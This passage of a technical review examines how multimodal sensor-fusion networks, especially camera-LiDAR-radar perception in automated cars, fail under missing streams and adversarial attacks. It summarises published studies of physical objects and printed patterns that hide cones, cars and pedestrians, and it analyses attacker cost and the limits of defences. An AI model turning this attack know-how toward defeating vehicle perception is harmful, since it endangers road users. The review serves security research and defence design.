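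Across the 27 combinations, networks whose layers had rotated further from their text-only counterparts had larger losses, with a correlation of 0.91 after adjusting for network family. The correlation alone does not show that the rotation caused the losses. The edit is better evidence of this, at least for the cross-attention network, because it changed the rotation and recovered about half the shortfall.

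### Damage before and during fusion

Part of the shortfall can arise before a network combines its streams. In *MER-DG*, Yarici and AlRegib (2026) trained a network on video and sound from EPIC-Kitchens, then tested the part that processes each stream alone. Their test protocol differs from that of Yang and colleagues, so the scores are not comparable with those above.

On clips from kitchens that appeared in training, the fused network was right 77.21% of the time. A video network trained alone reached 76.45%, while the video part of the fused network reached 73.28%. The evidence loss from removing sound was therefore 0.76 points, and the shortfall was 3.17 points. A sound network trained alone reached 55.37%, while the sound part of the fused network reached 52.49%. The evidence loss from removing video was therefore 21.84 points, and the shortfall was 2.88 points. The two shortfalls are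 similar, although video carried far more evidence than sound.

Yarici and AlRegib attribute the damage to patterns between streams that hold only under particular recording conditions. In a quiet kitchen, for example, a burst of sound accompanies each visible movement of a knife. A network trained on the combined features can rely on that pattern and neglect the look of the knife or the rhythm of the chopping, either of which would be enough alone. Background noise in another kitchen disrupts the pattern. In kitchens absent from training, the fused network was right 59.09% of the time and a network trained on video alone 59.46%, so adding a working microphone did not help.

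They then added a training term that keeps each stream's features varied. On familiar kitchens, this brought the video part back to 75.92% and the sound part to 54.97%, but lowered the score with both streams present by 0.33 points. A fusion layer that perfectly identified the failed stream could not have achieved this recovery alone, because it would still have received the weaker features.

The combining step can do further damage. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MERP*, trained a six-layer network to recognise emotions from complete text, video and sound, then replaced one or two of the streams with zeros. They measured how much attention (the weight a layer gives to each position in its input) went to the emptied positions, with 1 meaning an equal share. This value rose from 1.05 in the first layer to 1.24 in the last with one stream missing, and from 1.17 to 1.60 with two missing.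 The network thus gave extra weight to positions that contained no evidence, and each layer mixed them further into the information from the remaining streams.

Zhao and colleagues report that, with only sound available, their system reached an F1 score of 0.473, while an earlier one, LDDU, reached 0.022. Both systems received the same evidence, so the difference must come from the networks and how they make decisions. An F1 score near zero can mean that a system hardly ever predicts any emotion, in which case a lower threshold might recover part of the loss. The large gap was also specific to this extreme test. With a random 20% of streams missing, the new system beat the best of the others by only 0.004 on the same dataset.

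### Adversarial training that weakens the other stream

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Sensor Fusion Models*, studied detectors that find cars, pedestrians and cyclists using a camera and a LiDAR. Adversarial training against attacks on one sensor often made the detector less robust to attacks on the other.

The weighted sum suggests one way this could happen. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR measure the same distance and the network gives each a weight of 0.5, so an attack of size e on either shifts the output by e/2. If training includes attacks on the camera only, the best response is to move all the weight to the LiDAR. Camera attacks then have no effect, but a LiDAR attack shifts the output by the full e. Clean accuracy does not change, so tests on clean data or camera attacks would not reveal the problem.

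This explanation is incomplete, because training against image attacks sometimes made a detector less robust even to image attacks. It also badly reduced performance on clean data. On Waymo, a driving dataset, the early-fusion detector's mean average precision fell from 0.361 to 0.200 after this training. Even with both sensors working, it did worse than a detector that used only LiDAR, which scored 0.238. The drop of 0.161 exceeded the evidence loss of 0.123 from removing the camera altogether.

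Wang and colleagues suspect that attacks on every pixel are too severe to train on and make the detector report too few objects. Training with attacks confined to the boxes around cars did less harm to performance on clean inputs and to robustness against attacks on the other sensor.

Training against attacks on both sensors at once reduced many of these side effects but improved robustness only slightly. In the two-sensor example, this training would not guide the weights, because an attacker who adds e to both readings shifts the output by e whether the weights are 0.5 and 0.5 or 0 and 1.

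Kim and Ghosh reach a more favourable conclusion about joint training for a linear classifier. They prove that it can protect against single-source attacks as well as training designed for those attacks, provided that the sensors' unique contributions are not too unequal. With the earlier weights of 1, 3 and 4, and changes of up to ε in every value, an attack on both sensors reduces the score by 8ε however the classifier divides the shared weight between them. The split of 3 and 1 limits any single-source attack to 4ε, but a split of 0 and 4, which puts all the shared weight on the LiDAR, lets an attack on the LiDAR reduce the score by 7ε. Joint training can therefore find the best split, but its objective does not favour that split over the others.

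Wang and colleagues found that fused detectors without any special training were usually more robust to an attack on one sensor than a detector that used that sensor alone. Yang and colleagues, however, found that such fusion had no significant advantage over a single-stream network under the same attack on KITTI and EPIC-Kitchens. The strength of the attacks may explain part of the disagreement, since Wang and colleagues also report that every detector performed very badly under the strongest image attacks.

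The two groups also disagree about whether combining the streams early or late is more robust. Wang and colleagues found early fusion more robust than late fusion against attacks on the whole image, although the difference largely disappeared after adversarial training. In the test with video frames, early fusion was right 22.5% of the time when one of five frames was attacked, compared with 67.0% for late fusion. Yang and colleagues suggest that early fusion lets the attacked input influence how the network processes the clean ones.

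Yang and colleagues also compared their robust fusion, which retrains only the fusion step, with adversarial training of the whole network on the film reviews. Training the whole network gave slightly better accuracy under attack, by 1.2 points for sound, 0.4 for video and 3.8 for text, but its accuracy on clean reviews was only 61.2%, compared with 82.0% for robust fusion.

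## Attacker cost and worst-case guarantees

Many security researchers treat sensor fusion as a defence in its own right. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, set out the reasoning before testing it. In outline, it runs:

1. An attacker does not, or cannot, corrupt every sensor at once.
2. A sensor that he has not corrupted still gives the right answer.
3. Therefore some fusion rule can rely on the clean sensor and defeat the attack.

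The claim about the clean sensor is true only of redundant information, so it fails for the colour of a traffic light.

Where the sensors are redundant, the conclusion does follow, but it promises less than it seems to. If an attacker falsifies the camera, a rule that reads only the LiDAR defeats him. If he falsifies the LiDAR, a rule that reads only the camera does. But the designer has to install a rule before knowing which attack will come. Two statements are easy to confuse here:

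- For every attack, there is a rule that gives the right answer.
- There is a rule that gives the right answer under every attack.

Two copies of a bit satisfy only the weaker statement, but three copies satisfy both if only one is false, because the other two form a majority. The argument therefore needs the further premise that the clean streams overlap enough to identify the false one. The network in the car must also follow a rule such as majority voting, and digital attacks on single streams show that ordinary training does not ensure this.

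### The price of changing the answer

Even without a guarantee, extra sensors can make an attack more expensive. Let c(S) be the price of the cheapest way to corrupt every stream in a set S, where the price may stand for equipment, access, knowledge or the size of the change. For a given fusion rule,

attacker cost = min c(S) over all sets S whose corruption can change the answer

Suppose corrupting a camera costs 2 units, a radar 3 and a LiDAR 4, and that corrupting several costs the sum of their prices.

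| Evidence and fusion rule | Cheapest successful attack | Attacker cost |
|---|---|---|
| One bit, copied in three streams, majority vote | Camera and radar | 5 |
| Three separate bits, one in each stream, all needed | Camera | 2 |
| One distance, copied in three streams, averaged | Camera | 2 |

Redundancy raises the attacker's cost in the top row because the attacker has to corrupt enough sensors to win a vote. If all sensors cost the same to corrupt, every two sensors added to the vote would raise the attacker's cost by the cost of corrupting one. With complementary evidence, an extra sensor never raises the attacker's cost, and lowers it if the new sensor costs less to corrupt than any of the others. Averaging redundant sensors loses the protection of a vote, because one false reading is enough to shift the result.

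No rule could guarantee an attacker cost above 5 with the three copies. If the camera and radar output 0 while the LiDAR outputs 1, the attacker has falsified either the camera and radar, at a cost of 5, or the LiDAR, at a cost of 4. The rule gives the same answer in both cases, so one of the two attacks succeeds, at a cost of at most 5.

However, a majority vote is not always the best rule. If corrupting the LiDAR cost 6, an attacker could still fool the vote at a cost of 5, but fooling a car that used only the LiDAR would cost 6. Weighting each stream's vote by the cost of corrupting it handles both cases, because an attacker must then corrupt streams that account for at least half the total cost.

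The cost also depends on which error the attacker wants. Suppose a car has only the camera and the LiDAR, and stops if either detects a pedestrian. Hiding a pedestrian requires corrupting both sensors, which costs 6 units, but inventing one requires corrupting only the camera, which costs 2. If the car stops only when both sensors detect a pedestrian, hiding one costs 2 and inventing one costs 6. If the car relies on the LiDAR alone, each error costs 4, and no rule for these two sensors makes both errors cost more than 4. A report that fusion makes hiding an object harder should therefore also give the cost of inventing one.

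### One object that reaches several sensors

Adding up the costs of attacking individual sensors assumes that the attacker must attack each one separately. This assumption fails when a common cause misleads several sensors at once. For example, if one object with a cost of 3 units misleads both the camera and the LiDAR, the attacker wins the three-way vote at a cost of 3 units instead of 5.

Adding sensors can lower the attacker cost. Suppose a sticker costing 2 units misleads every camera that sees it. In a vote between one camera, one radar and one LiDAR, the sticker changes only one of the three votes. If the manufacturer adds two more cameras, it changes three of the five, and the attacker cost falls from 5 to 2. The manufacturer can avoid this by giving all the cameras a single shared vote, but it must first recognise that one cause can affect them all.

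Cao and colleagues attacked a camera and a LiDAR together by altering the shape of a single object. They reasoned that separate attacks on the two sensors would add up in cost and need precise timing, and that using one object would avoid both problems. They tested the attack on Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, two open-source driving systems in which one network processes camera images, another processes LiDAR data, and fixed rules combine the detections. The attacker had full knowledge of both networks. An attack counted as successful only if both networks missed the object, so no rule for combining their detections could have recovered it.

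The tests used four pairs of networks and 100 recorded road scenes for each type of object. The networks had detected the ordinary object in every scene. They missed the altered traffic cone and bench in every scene, and an altered toy car in 91% to 97% of scenes. Random changes of about the same size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so testing only with random changes would have made the system look fairly safe.

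The attack's success rate fell only gradually as the limit on the change tightened. The attack succeeded in 100% of scenes when each point on the cone's surface could move by up to 2 centimetres along each axis, in 93% at 1 centimetre, and in 76% at half a centimetre. The attacker could also succeed with less knowledge, since toy cars designed against one pair of networks worked against the other pairs about 75% of the time.

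The physical evidence is more limited. In frames recorded from a real vehicle, a LiDAR network detected an altered cube in 1 of 108 and an ordinary cube in 84 of 99. Cao and colleagues tested both sensors together only on a miniature road, where both networks missed a small altered cone at 18 of 20 positions. In a simulator, a car controlled by Apollo hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and stopped for the ordinary one in all 100. Nobody drove a real automated car at the object, because of cost and safety.

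These results show weaknesses in the networks more than a low limit on how robust fusion can be. In a survey of 105 people, respondents found the altered cone as innocent-looking as an ordinary one, so the camera image presumably still showed a recognisable cone that a better network might have detected.

Radar would add a third source of information, but an object's shape affects radar echoes too, so Cao and colleagues expected radar to make the attack harder but not impossible. *SoK*, a systematic review of attacks on vehicle perception (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), cites a later study by Zhu and colleagues in which objects interfered with camera, LiDAR and radar at the same time.

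### Objects that stay in view

Many detectors also use earlier frames, and a clean earlier frame can act as one more uncorrupted stream. But an object that stays in view can corrupt those frames too. Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AdvMTO*, measured this effect on BEVFormer, a camera-based detector with a memory of past frames. They inserted an altered traffic cone into the current frame and then changed only the earlier frames. The detector gave the altered cone an average score of 0.24 when the earlier frames showed an ordinary cone, and 0.10 when they also showed the altered one. The share of successful attacks rose from 71% to 86%.

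The full study used 919 placements of a simulated cone in recorded street scenes, divided between designing the attack, choosing its settings and testing it. The attacker again had full knowledge of each detector. An attack succeeded if it lowered the cone's score from at least 0.3 to below 0.3. Cui and colleagues succeeded in 85% of test cases on BEVFormer. On two detectors that fuse camera and LiDAR, they succeeded in 100% of cases for DeepInteraction and 81% for BEVFusion.

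They then showed the altered cone to one sensor at a time and the ordinary cone to the other. The table gives the average detection scores.

| Sensors that received the altered cone | BEVFusion | DeepInteraction |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Camera only | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| LiDAR only | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Both | 0.18 | 0.02 |

For DeepInteraction, changing only the camera input was nearly as effective as changing both the camera and LiDAR inputs, so the clean LiDAR gave hardly any protection. BEVFusion depended more on the LiDAR. A designer therefore cannot tell which input is a detector's weak point just by knowing which sensors it uses. The scores for one altered sensor may overstate the detectors' robustness, because Cui and colleagues did not redesign the cone for an attacker who could reach only that sensor.

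### The cheapest stream to reach

If corrupting one sensor stream is enough to change the output, an attacker does not need a disturbance that affects several streams at once. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) argue in *Fusion Is Not Enough* that a fused detector is only as safe as its most vulnerable stream. They attacked through the camera because a printed pattern is cheap, whereas earlier attacks involving LiDAR required laser equipment or industrial 3D printers.

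On nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, versions of five fusion detectors trained on LiDAR alone had a mean average precision of 0.576 to 0.692. The full versions scored 0.007 to 0.088 higher. LiDAR alone therefore provided most of the evidence needed for the task, so the camera did not look like a promising target.

Cheng and colleagues first digitally placed a pattern on the road in front of a stationary car. The attacker knew the detector and had recordings of the scene. Mean average precision fell from 0.824 to 0.353 for BEVFusion-PKU and from 0.886 to 0.553 for BEVFusion-MIT, a separate design with a similar name. The other four fusion detectors were almost unaffected.

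Removing the camera from BEVFusion-PKU lowered its score by only 0.030 in the published comparison, while the attack pattern lowered it by 0.471. The two figures come from different sets of scenes, so the difference between them is not exact, but it is too large for the loss of camera information to explain much of the drop under attack. BEVFormer, which uses cameras and no LiDAR, still scored 0.514 under the same kind of attack. BEVFusion-PKU scored well above BEVFormer before the attack and well below it afterward.

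Cheng and colleagues attribute the difference between the detectors to the networks that process the images. Both vulnerable detectors use a network that relates distant parts of the image, so a pattern on the road can affect how the detector handles a pedestrian several metres away. When the researchers retrained BEVFusion-MIT with a network that relates mainly neighbouring pixels, the sensitive regions shrank towards the objects. They recommend that design, but they did not repeat the attack on it, and a map of sensitive regions is weaker evidence.

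The choice of image network did not protect an object that carried the pattern itself. When Cheng and colleagues placed the pattern on a vehicle ahead, the vehicle's average detection score across all six fusion detectors fell from 0.728 to 0.156, below their detection threshold of 0.3. Scores for other objects barely changed. The vehicle's score from BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, fell from 0.955 to 0.095, so adding LiDAR raised the score under attack by only about 0.06.

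In a physical test, three people were photographed on a closed road with and without a printed pattern on the ground, and the photographs were inserted into recorded driving data. With the pattern, the average score for the people fell from 0.672 to 0.217. The LiDAR data came from the original recording, so the camera and LiDAR were not viewing the same scene.

These results apply to networks that merge the streams' data or features. In a system like Apollo, which combines detections made separately from each sensor, a camera attack corrupts only the camera's detections, and the attack's success depends on how much weight the system gives them. Comparing the two sets of detections could expose the attack but might not show which set to trust.

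Zhou and colleagues found a similar imbalance between camera and radar. They applied eight kinds of disturbance to the camera and three to the radar. The table shows how the strongest vertical motion blur and the largest radar distance error, 200%, affected four of the five networks. It gives relative changes because the clean scores differed between the camera and radar tests.

| Network and measure | Camera blurred | Radar distances falsified |
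|---|---|---|
| RADIANT, detection score | −25% | −4% |
| CRN, detection score | −25% | −8% |
| Cam&mmWave, average depth error | +412% | +13% |
| DORN, average depth error | +333% | +17% |

Zhou and colleagues explain that the detection networks usually find objects in the camera image first and then discard radar points that match none of them. This filter removes false radar points, but it also removes true ones when the camera has missed the object. The small numbers in the last column therefore do not show that radar is a strong backup. Attacking such a system takes about as much effort as blurring its camera, however well the radar works.

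Zhou and colleagues suggest settling disagreements between sensors by comparing each one with a prediction based on earlier frames, but they have not tested this. The comparison could expose a sudden disturbance such as motion blur, but the BEVFormer results suggest it would work less well against an object already in the earlier frames.

### What a higher cost achieves

A manufacturer might reply that no car is safe from every attacker, and that a defence is worthwhile if it prevents most attacks. If 100 people would spend 2 units to attack a car but only 10 would spend 5, raising the cost from 2 to 5 prevents 90% of the attacks. Worst-case accuracy does not reflect this benefit, because it is calculated on the assumption that an attack takes place.

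How long the benefit lasts depends on whether every attacker has to repeat the effort. Cheng and colleagues needed about 15 hours on a single graphics processor to design a pattern, including the search for the detector's weak regions. Anyone who obtained the finished pattern would need only a printer. Requiring extra equipment therefore deters attackers more reliably than requiring extra design work, which one person can do for everyone else.

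An attack that requires more from the attacker may also work in fewer places. With the pattern on the road 9 metres ahead, BEVFusion-PKU lost 59% of its mean average precision. At 9.5 metres it lost 9%, and at 10 metres 0.3%. Cao and colleagues give a braking distance of about 7 metres at 25 miles per hour. A car approaching at that speed would therefore detect objects almost normally until about 2.5 metres, or 0.2 seconds, before it had to brake, which leaves a little time to react to anything already in view. Cheng and colleagues point out that the danger is greater for a car waiting at a junction or crawling in traffic, which can remain close to the pattern for much longer.

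Other attacks have a longer range. Cao and colleagues' cone stayed hidden in more than 95% of tests on average at distances from 5 to 35 metres. In tests from 5 to 10 metres, DeepInteraction's average score for Cui and colleagues' cone never exceeded 0.06, whereas BEVFormer's rose from 0.07 at 6.5 metres to 0.60 at 10 metres. A safe distance measured for one attack and one detector therefore may not hold for others.

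An attacker who needs two separate attacks also gives the defender more chances to resist or detect them. If one device fools the camera in 80% of frames and another independently fools the LiDAR in 80%, both sensors fail in 64% of frames. In another 32%, exactly one sensor fails, and the disagreement between them can trigger an alarm.

Much of this advantage disappears when a common cause affects both sensors. If one object fools both in the same 80% of frames, they never disagree, so comparing them gives no warning. An attacker can also design false data to pass the comparison. Khan and colleagues describe attacks by Hallyburton and colleagues that were harder to detect because they kept the evidence consistent between camera and LiDAR.

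### From a higher cost to a guarantee

Experiments with attacks can only lower the estimate of the attacker cost. A successful attack sets an upper bound on that cost, but a failed one does not rule out another attack that would succeed at the same cost or less. A worst-case guarantee requires showing that every attack below some cost fails.

Testing BEVFusion with only an older attack would have made it look far more robust than it was. Cui and colleagues adapted the 2021 method of Cao and colleagues to their three detectors. The adapted attack hid the object in 73% of cases on DeepInteraction and 42% on BEVFormer, but in only 3% on BEVFusion. Cui and colleagues' own attack succeeded in 81% of cases on the same BEVFusion model. The adapted attack used a single shape for all scenes and did not change the object's colours, so the 3% may also understate what the older method could achieve.

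Cao and colleagues tried several ways of cleaning the sensor data before the networks read it. The best, a smoothing filter, reduced the attack's success rate with the cone to 66% without hiding ordinary cones. Retraining one camera network on altered objects reduced the rate for the bench to 69%. But the attacker did not adapt the object to the filter, and Cao and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks are known to bypass such filters, so the worst case for the filtered system is probably higher than 66%.

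Repeating the same attack in more scenes does not establish a worst-case guarantee. If an attack fails in 100 randomly chosen scenes, we can be about 95% confident that it succeeds in fewer than 3% of such scenes, because 0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But instead of choosing scenes at random, an attacker can search for any scenes where the attack does succeed, or change the attack.

A convincing test would let the attacker study the finished defence, redesign the attack against it, and try every stream and every combination that one cause could reach. The vehicle studies cover only parts of this:

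| Study | Streams attacked | Several at once | Test conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Camera, LiDAR | Yes | Recorded scenes, simulator, miniature road, real LiDAR |
| Cheng and colleagues | Camera | No | Recorded scenes, simulator, photographs of a printed pattern |
| Zhou and colleagues | Camera, radar | No | Recorded scenes |
| Cui and colleagues | Camera, LiDAR, earlier frames | Yes | Recorded scenes with a simulated object |

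None of the four tested a defence against an attacker who had adapted to it, and none used a complete automated car on a road.

The wider literature has similar gaps. Khan and colleagues selected 48 peer-reviewed studies from 2019 to 2025 out of 124 candidates and sorted them into 20 attack methods. Most of the studies attacked a single type of sensor, and only a few attacked fusion. They also criticise the shortage of real-world and long-term tests, and their own demonstration of a coordinated attack on two sensors was a simulation. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, also lists fragile fusion among the overlooked problems.

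Khan and colleagues also report that no defences take account of consistency between sensors. That may be too strong, since the odd-one-out network of Yang and colleagues compares streams. But Yang and colleagues tested it only against digital attacks on one stream at a time, not against an object that misleads two streams in the same way.

Only a proof can cover attacks that nobody has tried. The proof for a majority vote among three perfect copies covers them, but it assumes that the attacker reaches only one stream. Whether that is true depends on the physical sensors and what can affect them. For a car with six sensors, the designer would have to show that no single cause within the attacker's means can affect both sensors in any of the 15 pairs. Failing to find such a cause would be evidence for the assumption, but the search, like any test with known attacks, could miss one that nobody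 has tried.
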